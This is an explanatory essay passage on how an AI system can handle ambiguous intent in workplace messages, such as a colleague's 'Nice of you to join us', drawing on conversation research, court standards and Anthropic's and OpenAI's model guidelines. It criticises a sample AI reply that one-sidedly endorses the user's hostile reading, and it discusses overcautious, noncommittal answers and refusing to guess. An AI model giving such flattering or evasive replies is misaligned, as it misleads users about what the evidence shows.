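Besides acting against the speaker or doing nothing, the system can often set out the possible readings and give the grounds for each. A fact supports one reading over the others only if it is more likely under that reading. The whole team could see Ana's remark, but that isn't evidence of a reproach, because the whole team can also see a greeting typed into a meeting chat. Ben can also check the grounds, unlike a bare "60%". A percentage is worth giving if the developers have tested the system's confidence on similar remarks. Otherwise, "probably" or "I can't tell" is more honest.

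Attributing each reading to the person who holds it suits mediation and meeting records, but it works less well for an adviser that has heard only from Ben. If the adviser says "Ana would probably say she was joking," it attributes a reading to someone who hasn't offered one, and Ben may later treat that guess as an excuse Ana gave.

The system can also give advice that is sound on either reading. To find such advice, it helps to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, an exercise Anthropic recommends for users' requests. Suppose 1,000 people tell the same story as Ben, and 600 of their colleagues meant the remark as a reproach. Advising everyone to confront the colleague would lead to 400 unfair accusations, while assuring everyone that the remark was friendly would mislead 600 people. Suggesting a neutral question to the colleague suits nearly everyone, except people for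 whom asking is risky. Yuan and colleagues, who studied advice on ambiguous situations, didn't test whether users who get such neutral advice fare better.

Sometimes no option suits both readings of a message. If a message may be a threat and the recipient is deciding whether to meet the sender alone, mistaking a threat for a harmless message is far worse than the reverse. The system should advise caution and explain that this is because of the possible danger, without claiming that the sender probably meant harm.

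Another approach is to judge a remark by its effect. A manager can ask Ana to stop using the phrase because several people find it humiliating, and she can agree without confessing to anything. The effect is easier to establish than the intent because the manager can ask those people. But this approach makes speakers responsible for reactions they may not have foreseen, so it is a fairer basis for a request than for a punishment, at least the first time.

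Finally, the system can refer the matter to a person. EFF, an American digital rights group, recommends that automated systems flag and prioritise posts while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. It also wants human moderators to decide appeals and users to be able to add context to them. The Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that EFF endorses, would allow automated removal only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. They give no figure, but a platform could use the threshold rule to set one for each penalty.

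EFF also cites a leaked finding that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. If this means that 77% of the deleted posts were harmless, only 23% deserved deletion. Given the values in the table, 23% would be too low to justify even a warning.

Referring a case to a person helps only if that person can find out more than the system could. A reviewer who sees the same four seconds of text has little advantage. Meta's human reviewers and automated systems both missed the monkey emojis. A manager is in a much better position if they can speak to Ana and Ben, read the earlier messages and take responsibility for a decision.

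### Asking what the speaker meant

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) found that in informal conversation across 12 languages, someone asked for clarification roughly once every 1.4 minutes. Some requests were open ("Huh?"), some were about one part of what the speaker had said ("Who?"), and others offered an interpretation to confirm ("You mean the blue one?"). People tended to ask the most specific question they could, which leaves less work for the speaker.

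Ben could ask a specific question, such as "Did you mean I should have been on time?" That is easy to answer, but it offers Ana only the hostile reading and may sound like an accusation. He could instead ask about the underlying problem, for example, "Did my being late hold things up?" If Ana was annoyed, she can say so without admitting that she embarrassed him. Most of the everyday repairs that Dingemanse and colleagues studied were less delicate than this, so their results don't show which wording gets the most honest answer.

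Conversation research also gives a reason not to hold the timing of Ana's explanation against her. In *Repair After Next Turn*, the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff (1992) described a common sequence in which someone speaks, the reply reveals a misunderstanding, and the first speaker corrects it, often in the form "I don't mean that, I mean this". A sincere speaker can't correct a misunderstanding before noticing it, so an honest explanation would normally come after an objection, as Ana's came after Ben's.

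A question is worth asking if a likely answer would change what the system does next. The moderator in the earlier example is 60% confident that the poster meant harm, and would switch from removal to a warning below 50%. With the illustrative figures used earlier for denials, a public denial lowers the estimate only to 58%, so the moderator would remove the post anyway. If half the people who meant harm would admit it in private, a private denial lowers the estimate to 43%, and the moderator would issue a warning instead. That estimate assumes that admitting it is fairly safe. If the moderator punishes everyone who admits to hostile intent, people will soon stop admitting it, and private denials will become as uninformative as public ones.

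Questions also take time, and a user who has to answer five before getting any help may give up. Language models have not been good at judging how many to ask. In the block-building game that Bila and colleagues designed, one model asked too few questions and two asked too many. Developers could start by limiting the system to questions about the one or two facts that would change its estimate most, and have it give a provisional answer at the same time.

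### Two replies to Ben

Suppose Ben tells an AI system that he joined a call four minutes late, that Ana wrote "Nice of you to join us" in front of everyone, and that he is upset. He asks what she meant. A weak reply might be:

> That sounds really hurtful, and you're right to be upset. "Nice of you to join us" is a classic passive-aggressive line, and saying it in front of the whole team makes it worse. She might not have meant it badly, but I'd message her today and ask her not to embarrass you like that again.

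The third sentence expresses some doubt, but the rest of the reply assumes a reproach. It also treats the audience as evidence against her and doesn't ask Ben for anything he may have left out.

A better reply might be:

> I can see why that stung. I can't tell from the wording whether she was having a dig at you, because people also use that phrase as a friendly hello. Does she say it to other people who join late? And had lateness come up recently? If she says it to everyone, it was probably a greeting. If she'd been complaining about lateness that morning, I'd think a dig was more likely. You could also ask her privately: "Sorry I was late earlier. Did it hold things up?" That's reasonable to send whether or not she was annoyed. I'd wait for her answer before raising it with your manager.

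This reply sympathises with Ben without agreeing with his interpretation. It names two facts that would change the answer and explains how each would change it, so he can see that the system isn't avoiding the question. The message to Ana makes sense on either reading, and so does the advice to wait, because Ben can still complain tomorrow.

If Ben replies that Ana greets all latecomers this way, the system should say, "Then I think she was very probably just saying hello." Repeating that only Ana knows what she meant would ignore the evidence he has just given. If he instead reports that she added "as usual" and that two colleagues apologised to him afterwards, the system should tell him that she was probably criticising him, because few people who meant a friendly greeting would have added those words.

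### How courts act on doubtful intent

Courts also have to reach decisions despite uncertainty, and one way they handle this is to vary how much proof they require. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold rule gives 10/11, or about 91%. Courts don't attach a number to "beyond reasonable doubt", but the calculation shows why they require such strong proof before punishing someone. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, which makes sense if the two mistakes are about equally bad.

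Courts can also ask about a state of mind that is easier to establish than the speaker's purpose. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court could have required proof that the defendant wanted to threaten the singer he had messaged, or that he knew she would feel threatened. It required only recklessness, meaning that he knowingly took the risk that she would feel threatened. The majority thought this would protect enough innocent speech without making threats too hard to prosecute. Two justices dissented and would have let states convict based on how a reasonable person would understand the words.

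A workplace could apply a similar recklessness test to Ana. Nobody can observe what she wanted Ben to feel, but someone may be able to find out whether a colleague had told her last month that the phrase sounded like a telling-off. If so, she knew the risk; if not, she may not have thought of it, which would clear her under the test. The test therefore still protects a speaker who convincingly pretends not to have noticed the risk.

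In defamation cases, English courts disregard what the writer intended and give a statement a single meaning, the one an ordinary reasonable reader would take from it. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), a woman had written on Facebook that her former husband had "tried to strangle" her. The trial judge consulted a dictionary and decided that she was accusing him of trying to kill her. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and allowed her appeal, because people read Facebook posts quickly and casually, and an ordinary reader would have understood that he had grasped her by the throat.

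The rule produces a clear result, but a single official meaning hides any disagreement among real readers. That may be acceptable in a judgment that has to end a case. An AI system that borrows the approach should record its conclusion as "a reasonable reader would take this as a reproach" and keep it separate from any estimate of what Ana intended.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

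Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. These mostly cover what users want from the model and give little guidance on what to do when a user asks what someone else meant, but several of the principles still apply to Ben's question.

Anthropic wants Claude to convey its beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. Its description of deception includes true statements that create a false impression, including through selective emphasis and "misleading implicature". By that standard, a reply to Ben could be deceptive if it mentioned only the facts that made Ana look hostile. OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company's idea of honesty includes being truthful about a model's uncertainty.

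Anthropic also considers it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and calls this "epistemic cowardice". It says Claude should not treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Its position therefore supports leaving Ana's meaning open when the evidence is thin, but not merely to avoid upsetting Ben.

Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives "where relevant" and to be considerate towards people in a conversation even if Claude isn't working for them. If Claude negotiates for Ben, for instance, it should be honest with Ana without representing her interests. Companies that build products on Claude can switch off balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example to help people practise debating. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions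 to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. This promise is one of the document's "red-line principles", which the October revision left unchanged, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

The guidance on charitable reading is the easiest to misapply. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* records that the first Model Spec, from 2024, told models to "assume best intentions from the user or developer". Anthropic asks Claude to identify the most plausible interpretation of a request and, in borderline cases, to consider what would happen if it acted on the charitable one. For example, someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is probably curious or worried about safety.

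A system can be charitable to both Ben and Ana by assuming that he is describing the call honestly and that she was greeting him, since an honest person can misread a greeting. But charity is about how to treat people when in doubt, and it shouldn't change the estimate of what Ana meant. If 60% of such remarks are reproaches, a charitable system can advise Ben to give Ana the benefit of the doubt, but it can't tell him that she probably meant well.

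OpenAI's current text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that would substitute the model's judgment for the person's. Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings if it can and ask for clarification as needed. In an OpenAI example close to Ben's situation, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. Likewise, it is still Ben's choice whether to write to Ana after he hears the doubts.

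These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. The web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's behaviour might not always match it, and an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said something similar about the models in use at the time.

### Objections to leaving the meaning open

Some remarks are plainly abusive, and presenting an innocent reading alongside the hostile one can insult the victim. If someone sends a colleague a slur and a picture of a noose, "some people might see this as a joke" is a bad answer. The approach doesn't require giving both readings equal space. A system that is 99% confident should say so, and can leave out the other 1% unless a serious penalty depends on it. This only works if the system recognises plain cases, and Bisharat and colleagues found that models trained on soft labels can be too cautious about them.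 A developer who trains a model to consider several readings therefore has to check that it is still confident in plain cases.

A harder objection is that uncertainty protects people who choose deniable wording on purpose. Someone who wants to needle Ben can keep every remark at 50%, and a system that judges the remarks one at a time will never act. The system should judge them together. Suppose it starts out 10% confident that someone is needling Ben, and each remark is twice as likely if they are than if they aren't. One remark raises that confidence to 18%, and five raise it to 78%. A request to stop can come sooner if it is based on the effect of the remarks, because it then needs no finding about intent.

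Relying on a pattern of remarks works only if somebody keeps a record and each remark is independent evidence, so five uses of one running joke shouldn't count as five. A person who spreads deniable insults among many targets may never reveal a pattern to any of them, and searching everybody's messages for one would amount to surveillance. A speaker's first such remark will often go unpunished, and a platform unwilling to allow that would have to penalize more innocent people.

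Other critics will find the answers useless, and they are partly right. "Tone is hard to read in text, and only she knows what she meant" is true of almost any message, so Ben learns nothing from it. A useful answer depends on the facts of his case. Developers can test for this by adding a strong clue to a prompt, such as Ana's habit of greeting everyone the same way, and checking whether the reply changes. But sometimes there are no clues. If Ana is a stranger who has left the company, the honest answer may be little more than "I don't know", and better wording won't make it much more helpful.

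When a user has heard the caveats and still wants to know what the system thinks, it should tell them. It could tell Ben, "If I had to guess, I'd say she was annoyed, maybe 60–40, but I've only heard your side." That answers his question, and refusing to guess would treat him as unable to handle a probability. He may remember "she was annoyed" and forget the rest. The system can reduce that risk by repeating its doubt when he is about to do something he can't easily undo, such as filing a formal complaint, but it can't prevent him from quoting its guess to Ana as proof.
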